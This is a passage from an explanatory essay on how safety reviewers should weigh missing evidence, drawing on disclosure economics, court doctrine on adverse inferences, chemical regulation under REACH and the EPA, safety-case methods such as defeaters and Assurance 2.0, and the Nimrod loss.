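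To interpret silence, a reviewer needs to estimate how often a company with good news would have published it. If nine in ten makers of safe products publish, silence raises the probability of danger to 91 percent. If hardly any do, silence barely changes the probability. Kaur found that hardly any AI laboratory reports what share of dangerous models its red team catches, so one laboratory's silence about this figure is weak evidence that its team performs badly. A reviewer can learn more by asking for the figure, since refusing to share it privately is more unusual than not publishing it.

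### Avoiding a test and being unable to afford one

The companies in the example chose which products to test without any idea of the result, but real companies often have some idea. An engineer may have noticed that a prototype braked late, and a manager may prefer not to commission a test that would document the problem.

The table compares three situations in which half of all products are unsafe and companies hide bad results. The last column applies if a company can prove that it never ran the test, for instance with confirmation from the only laboratory able to run it.

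| Situation | Safe products tested | Unsafe products tested | Chance of danger if the company is silent | Chance of danger if it proves it ran no test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing is routine | 80% | 80% | 83% | 50% |
| Companies avoid tests they expect to fail | 80% | 20% | 83% | 80% |
| Testing is expensive | 20% | 20% | 56% | 50% |

Avoidance doesn't affect the fourth column, because a company with an unsafe product is silent whether it hid a bad result or never looked for one. The reviewer can't tell which happened and doesn't need to. Avoidance does greatly affect the last column, because "We never tested it" fully answers the suspicion only if the reason for not testing had nothing to do with the likely result. In that case, the likelihood ratio is 1, as it was for the robot company that kept no records.

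Even when a company skips a test because of its cost, that decision can be evidence about the likely result. Suppose a good result would be worth £100,000 to a company and the test costs £60,000. A company that is 90 percent confident of passing can expect to gain £90,000, so it tests. A company that is 50 percent confident can expect only £50,000, so it doesn't, even if it would have published a bad result. Its decision is some evidence that it was less confident. If the test cost £200,000, neither company would run it, and a reviewer could infer nothing about their confidence. If it cost £1,000, both would run it, and a company that hadn't would need to explain why.

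A reviewer should find out what the test would have cost. The delivery-robot company could phone its depots to report 50 invented injuries for a few days of one employee's time, so expense is unlikely to be why it didn't. The company's other choices are also evidence. If it paid for expensive tests of the features it was proud of, or cancelled a study after seeing the first results, it is more likely that it skipped this test to avoid a bad result. If competitors of the same size also skipped the test, expense is a better explanation.

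Sometimes a developer didn't run a test because nobody thought of it. Internal documents can rule out this explanation. Four months before Challenger's last launch, Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, asked for the air temperatures at earlier launches. At least one person there had therefore thought of looking, though his request doesn't show that anyone feared the answer.

### Whether people are sceptical enough of silence

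Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the unravelling argument in a laboratory with a game much like the example of the five robot companies. A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when receivers guessed high. Reporting was free, and receivers knew that the sender always had a number, so in theory they should have guessed 1 whenever the sender was silent.

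Senders reported favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, and on average they correctly predicted how receivers would respond to silence. Many receivers were not sceptical enough, at least until they had received repeated feedback. Suppose senders withhold every 1 and 2 and report everything else. The average withheld number is then 1.5, but a receiver who doesn't consider why the sender is silent will guess 3, so a sender who expects that guess has good reason to hide a 2.

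Jin and colleagues found too little scepticism in a guessing game when players lacked feedback. A safety review is much more complex than the game, and reviewers have more practice at being suspicious, but they also get very little feedback about missing evidence. If a developer skips a test and the product causes no obvious harm for five years, the reviewer never learns what the test would have found.

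Shoppers seem to make the same mistake. The economist Alan Mathios studied salad dressings in American supermarkets before and after a 1990s law made nutrition labels compulsory. Low-fat dressings already had labels, while most of the fattier ones did not. Once every bottle needed a label, the fattiest dressings lost market share. That shouldn't have happened if shoppers had already guessed why the labels were missing.

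### What courts infer from missing evidence

Courts drew conclusions from withheld evidence long before economists had a theory of it. In *Armory v Delamirie*, a 1722 London case, a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop to have it valued. The apprentice removed the stones, and the goldsmith wouldn't give them back. Because the goldsmith did not produce the jewel in court, the judge told the jury to assume the stones were of the finest quality. The goldsmith could easily have shown the stones, and everyone knew he had taken them, so this was close to the case Grossman and Milgrom later analysed.

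Lawyers call such a conclusion an adverse inference. Modern courts are more careful about when to draw one. Since 2015, the American federal rules for civil cases have let a court presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the party that lost them intended to deprive its opponent of them. The drafting committee explained that records lost through negligence might have favoured either side. In statistical terms, it treated careless loss as unrelated to what the records contained.

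English courts treat absent witnesses similarly. In *Wisniewski v Central Manchester Health Authority* (1998), a medical negligence case, the Court of Appeal said that a judge may draw an adverse inference from a witness's absence only if the other side has already produced some evidence on the point and the absence has no satisfactory explanation. Both conditions make sense in terms of probability, because a witness's absence multiplies the prior odds and a good explanation brings that multiplier back towards 1.

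Evidence that never existed is harder to deal with. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), the claim was that noise on the company's ships had damaged a worker's hearing. The company had failed in its duty to measure the noise, and the trial judge rejected the claim for lack of evidence that the noise was excessive. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision, saying that in such a case a court should judge the worker's evidence benevolently and the employer's critically.

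The court could rule against the company without finding that it suspected its ships were too loud. Part of the reason was that it would be unfair for an employer to win because of missing evidence that its own breach of duty caused. A safety reviewer can borrow this principle, but should keep it separate from the estimate of danger. The breach may be a good reason to decide against the company even if it hardly changes the probability that the ships were too loud. In *Mackenzie v Alcoa Manufacturing* (2019), the Court of Appeal made clear that courts need not favour the worker every time noise surveys are missing.

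### Who has to prove what

An adverse inference changes how probable danger seems, while the burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence is still inadequate. Suppose a reviewer thinks an untested product has a 50 percent chance of being unsafe. If the company must show that the product is safe, it has failed. If a regulator must show that it is dangerous, the regulator has failed, and the company can keep selling it. On the night before the Challenger launch, the burden shifted from the people who wanted to launch to the people who didn't.

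REACH, the European Union's main law on chemicals, puts the burden on companies. Where the law requires registration, Article 5, *No data, no market* (2014), prohibits companies from making a substance in the EU or putting it on the market until they have registered it. According to *Registration*, guidance from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority, registration is generally required from one tonne a year. The company has to collect information on the substance's properties and uses, and assess its hazards. The amount of data required rises with the quantity sold, at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes.

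Under this rule, no one has to guess why a company has no data. Officials don't have to infer that an unregistered chemical is dangerous, and the company can't avoid the rule by showing that its ignorance was innocent.

Earlier rules in Europe and the United States were more lenient about untested chemicals. Europe exempted about 100,000 chemicals that had been on the market by September 1981 from the tests it required for new ones, so it was often cheaper to keep selling an old, untested chemical than to develop a safer replacement. In the United States, a 1976 law let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) order tests only after finding that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that people were exposed to it on a large scale. It was hard to show such a risk without the data that the tests would have provided. Congress made it easier to order tests in 2016.

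### Safety factors for missing studies

A regulator can also accept incomplete data and set a stricter limit to make up for it. The EPA does this when it calculates a reference dose, the amount of a chemical that people could take in every day without appreciable risk. It typically starts with the highest dose that caused no observed harm in a key study, usually of animals, and divides it by several uncertainty factors, which an EPA technical panel reviewed in 2002.

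| What the data leave uncertain | Usual factor |
|---|---|
| Whether people are more sensitive than the animals | 10, or 3 after a separate adjustment for the dose reaching the body |
| Whether some people are more sensitive than others | 10 |
| Effects of lifelong exposure, if the study was shorter | 10 |
| The harmless dose, if every dose tested caused harm | 10 |
| Effects on reproduction and development, if one of two key studies is missing | 3 |
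| The same effects, if both studies are missing | 10 |

The 3 stands for the square root of 10, so two such factors together count as 10.

Suppose the available studies found no harm in animals at 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. With complete data, the first two factors would give a reference dose of 1 milligram. If one of the two key studies on reproduction and development is missing, the reference dose drops to about 0.33 milligrams. If both are missing, it drops to 0.1 milligrams.

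The last two factors exist because a missing study might have found harm at a lower dose. The panel cited work by Dourson and colleagues, who in 1992 compared the harmless doses found in long-term studies of dogs, rats and mice with those found in reproductive and developmental studies of rats. They concluded that the reproductive and developmental studies helped identify the lowest harmless dose, so an assessor should apply a factor if one was missing.

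This is a sensible way to choose a factor, but it relies on chemicals for which the studies exist. If companies tend to skip the studies they expect to go badly, the untested chemicals will be worse than the tested ones, and a factor based on the tested ones will be too small. The panel partly allowed for this. If other results raised a suspicion of harm to development, it wanted assessors setting the factor to consider what the missing data could reveal.

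EPA's panel also thought there should be a limit to how much a factor can compensate for. Five factors of 10 would multiply to 100,000, but the panel recommended a maximum total of 3,000. When four or more areas each need a full factor of 10, there is too little information to calculate a safe dose, and the panel recommended not setting a reference dose.

Since 1996, American law has required EPA to add an extra tenfold safety margin for infants and children when it assesses pesticides in food, partly because data about children may be incomplete. EPA may use a different margin only if reliable data show that it would be safe. Naidenko (2020), in *Application of the Food Quality Protection Act children's health safety factor*, examined how often EPA applied an extra margin. In assessments of 47 pesticides that were not organophosphates, EPA applied one in 4 of 31 cases of short-term exposure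 through food and 5 of 41 cases of long-term exposure. Some of these margins were threefold instead of tenfold. EPA applied the full tenfold margin to 11 of the 12 organophosphates assessed, a group of pesticides that can damage the nervous system.

Naidenko, who works for the Environmental Working Group, a campaigning organisation, calls this a missed opportunity to protect children. Many of these pesticides may have had good data, so the low numbers don't prove that EPA was wrong. Under EPA's guidance, assessors also consider whether the ordinary factors already protect children adequately. Still, EPA did not apply the law's default margin to most of the pesticides in the review. In 1998, the agency's scientists recommended a factor of 10 for short-term exposure to the fungicide tebuconazole, but in 2008 the agency adopted a factor of 3 based on an unpublished analysis.

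Even complete data on individual chemicals would leave out the combined effects of the many chemicals people encounter at once. The Brussels Times' *EU urged to tackle 'invisible' chemical risks with new regulatory factor* (2026) describes a proposal to add a factor for these effects to EU rules. It also reports that no major changes to REACH are expected soon.

### How strict to be about gaps

Strict rules are hardest on small developers because a study costs about the same whether a company sells one tonne of a chemical or a thousand. REACH reduces this problem by requiring less data for small quantities and requiring companies that register the same substance to share the results of animal tests. Requiring less data is reasonable when lower sales mean fewer people are exposed, though it doesn't help a worker who handles the chemical every day.

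A small company's silence is also weaker evidence of danger, because the company might not have been able to afford the test even if its product was safe. In the example, silence raises the probability of danger from 50 percent to 56 percent for the small company, compared with 83 percent for a company that could afford the test. But a lack of money is not evidence that the product is safe, so a reviewer can fully believe the company's explanation and still reject its claim. If society wants small companies to compete, subsidising their tests or letting them begin with a small, closely watched trial would be better than accepting claims without evidence.

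A more serious objection is that penalties for missing tests encourage bad tests. When a company registers a chemical under REACH, officials first check whether the file is complete, and the law excludes data quality from that check. Officials later examine only some of the files in detail.

EPA's factors create a similar temptation for companies to run weak studies. The technical panel noted that animal studies with about 50 animals in each group have trouble detecting effects that occur in fewer than 10 percent of them, so a dose that appears harmless may cause "a substantial response rate". If a dose harms one animal in ten, the chance of seeing no harm is 0.5 percent with 50 animals but 35 percent with 10. Yet the panel found that the agency had not tried to adjust the harmless dose for a study's statistical power. A company that skips a study can have its reference dose divided by 3,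 while one that runs a weak study may see no reduction if the assessor accepts it.

A reviewer can remove much of the temptation to run only a weak test by treating a company that does so as if it had published nothing about the strong one. Take the 60 companies that published nothing in the example where testing was routine, 50 of which have unsafe products. Suppose they all run a weak test that catches only 20 percent of unsafe products and never fails a safe one. The test catches 10 of the 50 unsafe products, so 40 unsafe products and 10 safe ones pass. A product that passes therefore has an 80 percent chance of being unsafe, only slightly lower than the 83 percent for a company that published nothing.

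Worse, leniency can make ignorance profitable. In 1985, the economists Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed that even a law requiring companies to publish all their test results can discourage testing. If companies obey it, buyers know that a silent company has run no test and so is not hiding a bad result. In the first row of the table above, the probability of danger after silence would fall from 83 to 50 percent. A company that dislikes the risk of a bad result can then avoid that risk by not testing. A duty to publish results therefore works best when companies also have a duty to test.

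A fixed safety factor has the same weakness for the most dangerous products. Suppose a company suspects that the two missing studies would show harm at such low doses that EPA would have to divide its reference dose by 100. If the company skips the studies, EPA divides the dose by only 10. The company benefits from not doing the studies, and the people exposed to the chemical get a limit ten times too high. The factor works as intended for a company that expects good results, because doing the studies could raise its limit tenfold.

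The penalty for a gap therefore has to be at least as large as the harm that the missing test could plausibly have revealed. If nobody can estimate that harm, refusing the claim is safer than choosing a penalty. Reviewers can also make it harder for developers to pass off a hidden result as a test that never happened. Since 2005, many leading medical journals have refused to publish clinical trials unless the researchers registered them before enrolling patients. If a registered trial produces no report, readers know that somebody started looking and can ask what happened.

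## Recording the gap in the safety case and deciding whether to fill it

Readers of a safety case usually can't see a gap in the evidence unless its writers recorded it, whereas anyone who consults a trial register can see that a result is missing. The people who knew about the gap may have left by the time it matters. Once the gap is recorded, someone has to decide whether to collect the evidence, accept the gap or refuse approval.

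### Assurance deficits and the confidence argument

*A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) recommends discussing assurance deficits, the gaps in knowledge behind a safety claim, separately from the main argument. The safety argument then contains only claims about the system and its hazards, while a linked confidence argument gives reasons to believe each step. For the delivery robots, "the robots brake before they reach a pedestrian" would belong in the safety argument, and "the depots would have recorded a collision" in the confidence argument. Mixing the two tends to produce a rambling argument whose weak points reviewers easily overlook.

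For each step, the confidence argument has to show that there are good grounds for it, that the authors have looked for gaps, and that the remaining gaps are tolerable. A gap can be tolerable because the missing evidence is unlikely to turn out badly, or because the rest of the safety case would hold up even if it did. If nobody has checked a program for infinite loops, for example, the reviewer should ask how likely a check would be to find one, and what an infinite loop would do to the patient or passenger.

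Hawkins and colleagues apply this to an insulin pump. One gap is that patients might modify their pumps, which would then no longer match the design document. They argue that the gap is acceptable because patients are generally responsible, there are no reports of tampering, and the pump's own checks would probably detect a modification and raise an alarm. The lack of reports is itself a clean record, and a weak one, since a patient who has modified a pump has little reason to tell the manufacturer. The pump's checks are a much better reason. A confidence argument can also rely on missing evidence, so a reviewer should examine its evidence as carefully as the evidence it defends.

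If a gap is not tolerable, the developer can change the design, for example by adding a hardware backup to software that cannot be tested well enough. The developer can also restrict how people use the system, find an independent source of evidence, or extend the existing tests. Hawkins and colleagues accept that not every gap can be closed and say the effort spent on each should reflect its risk.

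### Three kinds of defeater

In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2013) divide defeaters, or reasons a safety case might be wrong, into three kinds. Their example is the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. A rebutting defeater, such as "Tweety is a penguin", attacks the claim directly. An undermining defeater, such as "Tweety is actually a bat", attacks the evidence. An undercutting defeater, such as "Tweety is a young bird that can't fly yet", attacks the inference.

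The robot company claims, based on 80 clean returns, that fewer than 5 percent of its depots had an injury. The table gives one defeater of each kind for this claim.

| Kind of defeater | What it attacks | Example for the fleet | Where to look for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Unless insurers have received valid injury claims against five or more depots | Insurers' records |
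| Undermining | The evidence | But some managers left injuries off their returns | Camera footage and repair logs at depots that filed |
| Undercutting | The inference | Unless depots with injuries were less likely to file | Random visits to the 20 silent depots |

The undercutting defeater could ruin the argument even if all 80 returns were accurate. The same could happen if injured people couldn't find a depot's telephone number, because managers could fill in their forms honestly and still record nothing. Stricter rules for filling in the form would help with the undermining defeater but not with either of these problems.

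### Gaining confidence by removing doubts

Goodenough and colleagues base their method, which they later called eliminative argumentation, on Francis Bacon's idea that a claim gains support as people rule out the reasons it might be false. On this view, a successful test is useful only when someone identifies the doubt it removes.

Their main example is the keypad of a medical device. The claim is that its key markings are unambiguous, and part of the evidence is a log with no user errors, a clean record like the fleet's. They list four doubts about the log. Staff may have kept it inaccurately, there may have been too few trials, the users may have been unusual, and the conditions may have been unusual. The other evidence is a design review that found no ambiguities. It raises two more doubts, that the reviewers may have looked at an old design and that the review may have been poor.

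In the example, the developers have dealt with four of the six doubts, which Goodenough and colleagues write as 4|6. The other two are about the unusual users and the unusual conditions. Listing doubts in this way is a good way to handle missing evidence, because a check that nobody has done stays on the list as an unresolved doubt.

But the method treats each doubt as either removed or not, and evidence usually removes only part of a doubt. If insurers have received no claims against any depot, that removes the rebutting defeater as worded in the table, but there could still be injuries that led to no claim.

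### Why the count is not a probability

Goodenough and colleagues warn against reading 4|6 as a probability of two-thirds, but Graydon (2016), in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, thinks that even comparing such scores is unsafe. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who developed the notation, used it for a fixed series of tests in which each test included all the earlier ones. A theory that had passed four tests had therefore survived everything that a theory with three passes had survived, and more. The numbers ranked theories about the same subject but didn't measure the differences between them. Goodenough and colleagues dropped the fixed order, so 4|6 can now mean any four doubts out of six.

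This matters because some doubts are much more serious than others. Graydon imagines a test report with two possible defects. The testers may have tested the wrong version of the software, or a random memory error may have corrupted the report while someone was typing it. A developer who rules out only the memory error scores 1|2, the same as one who rules out only the wrong version.

An even worse argument could give the company a higher score. Suppose the company lists ten doubts and removes nine, about things like rounded hours and misspelt depot names. The remaining doubt is that the depots have no way of learning about injuries. The company scores 9|10, but its clean returns have a likelihood ratio of 1, so they are worth nothing as evidence.

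Goodenough and colleagues replied to this sort of worry in other papers, where they expect developers not to pad the list with trivial doubts and advise readers to look at how many doubts remain, not at the fraction removed. Graydon answers that two honest analysts can divide the same uncertainty differently. In an example from Goodenough and colleagues' own work, a gap in test coverage gives a score of 1|2 or 3|4 depending on which parts of the program the analyst counts. Looking at how many doubts remain works there, because one remains either way, but it doesn't help when that doubt is the serious one. Graydon knew of no study showing that defeaters are similar enough for the count to be reliable.

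More elaborate calculations haven't done much better. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve proposals and found that nine of them could give implausible results. Only two came with any empirical assessment. The list of remaining doubts is therefore more useful to a reviewer than any score calculated from it.

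### Doubts that nobody listed

A score of 6|6 means only that the developers removed every doubt they thought of. The company in Ladkin's sensor example never asked whether a logger could record its own crash, so this doubt would not have lowered the company's score. Goodenough and colleagues include a defeater for this problem in their keypad example, "Unless not all design errors relevant to keypad use have been identified". Recording this doubt is honest but doesn't find the missing errors.

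When reviewers say they can think of no further doubts, the value of that statement depends on how well they searched. A company can measure this with positive controls, for example by planting ten flaws in a copy of the safety case and giving it to reviewers who don't know where the flaws are. If the reviewers find only four, they have probably missed some of the real flaws too.

Another check is to have two teams list doubts separately. If one lists 12, the other lists 10, and 5 are on both lists, the capture-recapture formula gives an estimated total of 24. The teams have found 17 between them, so about 7 are missing. The true number is probably higher, since both teams will tend to notice the obvious doubts.

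It also helps if some reviewers come from outside the developer. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, say that AI developers inevitably have blind spots about their own systems. They recommend "safety-case red-teamers" from other organisations, whose explicit goal is to find flaws in the developer's reasoning.

### Residual doubts in Assurance 2.0

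Assurance 2.0 is a stricter method for building safety cases that aims to leave no credible doubt that could change the decision. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) explains that when a reviewer attaches a doubt to a claim, the method's software marks the claim as "unsupported", along with every claim that depends on it, up to the top of the safety case. If an investigation confirms the doubt, the claim normally stays "unsupported" and does not become "false", because a flaw in the argument for a claim doesn't show that the claim is untrue. The 20 silent depots should be treated the same way, because their silence leaves the company's claim without full support but doesn't prove that anyone got hurt.

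Some doubts are impossible to settle. Engineers might design a system to survive two simultaneous faults, for example, and have good reasons to expect no more than two, but a third could still occur. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, sort these residual doubts by risk, meaning the likelihood of harm multiplied by its severity. The risk from a *significant* doubt exceeds the acceptable limit, so the developer must remove or reduce it. The risk from a *minor* doubt is below the limit, but many minor doubts together might exceed it. If fallible people have to check proofs that a computer could not complete, ten such checks might be acceptable but a hundred might not. *Negligible* doubts are acceptable even in large numbers.

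Once the developers have accepted a residual doubt, the software treats it as false. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that this is odd, writing that they become confident in the absence of faults by ignoring the doubts that could expose them. They justify this by arguing that the ignored risks are small. That is reasonable for a third fault, because engineers usually have some data on how often faults occur. It is much less reasonable when the missing evidence is what someone would need to estimate the risk. Without knowing how likely it is that the silent depots have unreported injuries, nobody can show that the doubt is minor, so the reviewer should treat it as significant.

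The assessor finishes with a "sentencing statement", a signed judgement that the system is adequately safe, that it is unsafe, or that the case is insufficient to decide. The third option is useful because it lets the assessor reject a claim for lack of evidence without calling the system unsafe.

Barrett and colleagues tried Assurance 2.0 on part of a safety case for advanced AI, using the template by Goemans and colleagues for arguing that a model can't help with cyberattacks. The part they examined had only seven components. To be 95 percent confident in its conclusion, they needed to be 99.3 percent confident in each component, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. With 95 percent confidence in each, their confidence in the conclusion would be only 70 percent.

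Barrett and colleagues expected such high confidence to be very hard to reach, especially where it depends on judgements about the future, and a complete safety case has many more than seven components. The calculation assumes that the components are independent and that the conclusion needs all of them. Several different arguments for the same claim might make the target easier to reach. They also had language models act as a panel of experts, which made the probability estimates easier to reproduce. Reproducible estimates would stop a developer from choosing a convenient number, but the panel can still give the same wrong answer every time.

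They advise developers to prioritize doubts by considering how much each could reduce confidence in the main claim, whether it would break the logic of the argument, how likely it is to be correct, and how much work it would take to resolve. This doesn't depend on precise probabilities. Bloomfield and Rushby are more pessimistic about AI, warning that it may be infeasible to find good reasons for trusting a machine-learning system after it is built, because it lacks a design that could provide them.

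### Classifying doubts and writing them down

Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, collected defeaters from six safety arguments and sorted them into seven groups: faulty logic, the operating context, the validity of evidence, requirements, the system's structure, hostile action and uncertainty. Reviewers can use the groups as a checklist, although Gohar and colleagues warn that people who follow a checklist may stop thinking of new problems.

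Two of their examples give clean records too little weight. A drone battery's lack of faults is evidence that it is healthy if someone would have noticed a fault, but they reject this inference as "arguing from ignorance". They also give "The sUAS is safe because it has flown successfully in the last 100 flights" as a case of the gambler's fallacy (an sUAS is a small drone). The gambler's fallacy is the belief that past results change the odds of a process whose odds are already known, such as a fair roulette wheel. Nobody knows the drone's failure rate, and the flights help to estimate it. By the rule of three, 100 independent flights without a failure give an upper bound of 3 percent on the failure rate per flight. The argument's mistake is to treat this as enough to call the drone safe.

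*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by much the same team, proposes a standard form for recording each doubt. The team drew up 16 criteria from a review of 46 papers and organised the form around the questions what, why, who, when, where and how. Each card also has a status, such as open, mitigated or residual. They noticed that several published defeaters amounted to "Unless it doesn't work", which gives nobody anything to investigate. One of their cards describes a drone whose sensors sometimes disagree, so it switches between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. The card records that this happened in 15 of 100 test missions, that the proposed remedy isn't available on all aircraft, and that a risk of missing other aircraft remains.

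The robot company could write "some returns were unavailable" in its safety case, but a reviewer could do very little with that. If a server failure explains 12 of the 20 missing returns, as in the earlier example, a more useful record, adapted from the cards, might look like this:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What is in doubt? | The claim that fewer than 5 percent of the 100 depots had an injury. Twenty depots filed no return. |
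| Why is the evidence missing? | Twelve depots tried to file while the server was down. Nobody knows why the other eight did not file. |
| How much could it matter? | Injuries at five of the 20 would make the claim false. |
| Who is responsible? | An outside reviewer raised the doubt. The head of safety has to resolve it. |
| What happens next? | By 1 March, auditors will visit four of the eight unexplained depots, picked at random, and search their footage and repair logs. |
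| What would reopen the question? | A late return, an insurance claim, or signs that managers left injuries off their returns. |
| Status | Open |

The plan calls for four visits because, if four or more of the eight depots had injuries, four random visits would miss all of them less than 2 percent of the time. If the visits turn up no injuries, it is likely that at most three of the eight depots had any, which allows for one more among the 12 that tried to file. Without the explanation for those 12, the company would have needed nine visits.

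Gohar and colleagues warn that the cards can still mislead through "defeater hacking", in which people fill in many cards about small problems and leave out the serious ones. They have tried the cards on only two detailed examples and leave broader user tests to future work, so it is too early to say whether the cards improve reviews.

### Working out what the evidence is worth

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a system is unsafe. Approving it would bring a gain of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 100 if it isn't, and refusing it brings neither. With no further evidence, the average result of approval is:

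0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12

The reviewer should therefore refuse. Now suppose a perfect test is available. The system has an 80 percent chance of passing, in which case the reviewer approves it and gains 10. If it fails, the reviewer refuses and loses nothing. The average result is 0.8 × 10, or 8, so the test is worth up to 8.

Most tests are imperfect. Suppose another test passes every safe system but also passes a quarter of the unsafe ones. The chance that the system is unsafe and passes anyway is 0.2 × 0.25, or 5 percent, so the average result of approving whatever passes is:

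0.8 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 3

This test is worth 3. If it costs 5, the reviewer should refuse the system without running it. A test that passes 40 percent of unsafe systems is worth nothing, because the reviewer would still have no reason to prefer approval to refusal after a pass.

The value of a test also depends on what the reviewer believed beforehand:

| Chance that the system is unsafe | Best choice without a test | Value of a perfect test | Value of a test that passes a quarter of unsafe systems |
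|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Approve | 1 | 0.75 |
| 5% | Approve | 5 | 3.75 |
| 20% | Refuse | 8 | 3 |
| 50% | Refuse | 5 | 0 |

If the chance of danger is 1 percent and even a perfect test would cost 2, the reviewer should accept the gap and approve the system. At 50 percent, the imperfect test is useless because too many of the systems that pass it are unsafe. The reviewer doesn't need an exact probability. Without a test, refusing is better whenever the chance of danger is above about 9 percent, so people who disagree about whether it is 15 or 30 percent can still agree to refuse. When even a rough figure is hard to defend, conservative Bayesian inference can supply the least favourable one.

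The larger the loss from an unsafe system, the fewer unsafe systems a test can miss and still have value. If the loss were 1,000 instead of 100, the perfect test would still be worth 8, but the test that misses a quarter of unsafe systems would be worth nothing. A test would have to miss fewer than 4 percent of unsafe systems to have any value.

Tests can also be worth more together than separately. Suppose the loss is the original 100 and two tests each miss a quarter of unsafe systems, independently of each other. Only one unsafe system in 16 would pass both, so the pair is worth 6.75. The first test is worth 3 alone, and the second adds 3.75. A reviewer who judges each test separately might reject both, even when running the pair would be worthwhile.

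Another choice is to restrict the system. If the robots could operate only on quiet streets at walking pace, the gain might fall from 10 to 6 and the loss from 100 to 20. The average result of approval would then be 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 20, or 0.8, which is slightly better than refusing.

These sums add the company's gains to the pedestrians' losses, as if one person received both. Suppose the company gets all of the gain but would pay only 5 of the 100 if its robots turned out to be unsafe. Launching without a test then gives the company an average result of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5, or 7, and a perfect test would raise that to 8, so the test is worth 1 to the company and 8 to everyone together. A company can therefore honestly conclude that a test isn't worth the money when the public would want it done, which is one reason for regulators to penalise gaps. A reviewer might also refuse a system with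 a positive total because the people who would bear the losses never agreed to the risk.

### The hazards left open on the Nimrod

The safety case for the Nimrod, the Royal Air Force aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, shows that recording a gap is not enough. According to the summary of the official review, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified". Haddon-Cave, who led the review, said in a later speech that one of the risks not properly closed off destroyed the aircraft. Fuel pipes ran close to pipes at about 400 degrees in a bay with no fire suppression system, and the safety case did not address the absence of one. The document was still handed over as complete and signed off "during a PowerPoint session on a warm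 afternoon".

The fleet's own history should have worried the safety case's authors, but people treated earlier incidents as one-offs. Haddon-Cave described fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s that "did not ring alarm bells". In November 2004, less than two years before the fire, another Nimrod had a serious incident. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* reports that nobody considered what it meant for the rest of the fleet or for the safety case.

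None of the personnel or engineers at the Nimrod's home base helped write the safety case, and very few knew it existed. They knew the aircraft better than anyone, and a few days of their time would have provided better information at very little cost compared with the manufacturer's fee. The open hazards had no effect on the decision to approve the safety case. An open hazard that could destroy an aircraft should have stopped the approval until somebody had either dealt with it or signed a statement explaining why it was acceptable to fly.

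Haddon-Cave recommended that the people who fly and maintain an aircraft have a major role in writing its safety case, and that the document be short and easy to understand. He also wanted to rename it a "Risk Case", to remind its writers to manage risk rather than assume safety.

### Whether safety cases encourage bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that setting out to show that a system is safe tends to make people look for evidence that it is, and interpret unclear evidence as a sign of safety. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. Leveson thought engineers should try to show that the system is unsafe, because they would then look for different evidence and interpret it differently.

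The Nimrod fits this description, since its safety case began from the assumption that the aircraft was safe. Haddon-Cave said that military safety cases in general also tended to be "no more than self-fulfilling prophesies". Yet he wanted to reform safety cases rather than abolish them. He called them "invaluable" when people use them properly, because they provide a structure for anticipating and reducing risks.

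Bloomfield and colleagues accept the concern about confirmation bias. They answer that developers should deliberately raise doubts about their own argument and reviewers should add more. Eliminative argumentation comes closer to what Leveson wanted, because developers start from the claim that the system is unsafe and try to refute every reason for thinking so. Bloomfield and colleagues generally prefer a positive argument with defeaters attached, but their software supports both.

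These methods make it harder to overlook a doubt that somebody has raised. They do less to counter the motives of the people choosing which doubts to raise, who usually work for a company that wants approval. They also do not make anyone act on the answers, as the Nimrod's open hazards show. Outside reviewers are a better remedy for bias than a new notation, provided they can see the evidence and withhold approval.

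There is little evidence on whether safety cases make systems safer. Leveson complained that nobody had carefully compared them with other approaches. Such a comparison would be difficult, because major accidents are rare and industries have often adopted safety cases along with other reforms. After the Piper Alpha disaster, for example, Britain introduced safety cases for offshore platforms and also moved regulation of the platforms to a different agency, so a later fall in accidents could be due to either change. Bloomfield and colleagues cite engineers who report using eliminative argumentation successfully on real systems, but a successful project can't show what would have happened without it. Since so few people have looked for the benefit, the lack of evidence is only a weak argument against safety cases. It would be stronger if several good comparisons had found no difference.

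## Stating a safety claim so that evidence could refute it

The delivery company could record every doubt about its fleet and still claim only that "the fleet is safe". If a robot then broke someone's leg, the company could reply that no machine is perfect and that its robots are safe enough. It could give the same reply after ten broken legs, because it never stated how many injuries would be too many.

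A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be false. The philosopher Karl Popper used this test to separate science from non-science. He counted Einstein's theory of relativity as science because its predictions could fail, but not Freudian analysis, because its followers could fit it to anything a patient did. The test can be hard to apply. Herley and van Oorschot note in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* that Popper first called Darwinism untestable and later changed his mind. But a reviewer can ask a company what would convince it that it was wrong without first deciding what counts as science.

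### Why precautions accumulate

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that much advice about computer security fails this test. The argument has four steps:

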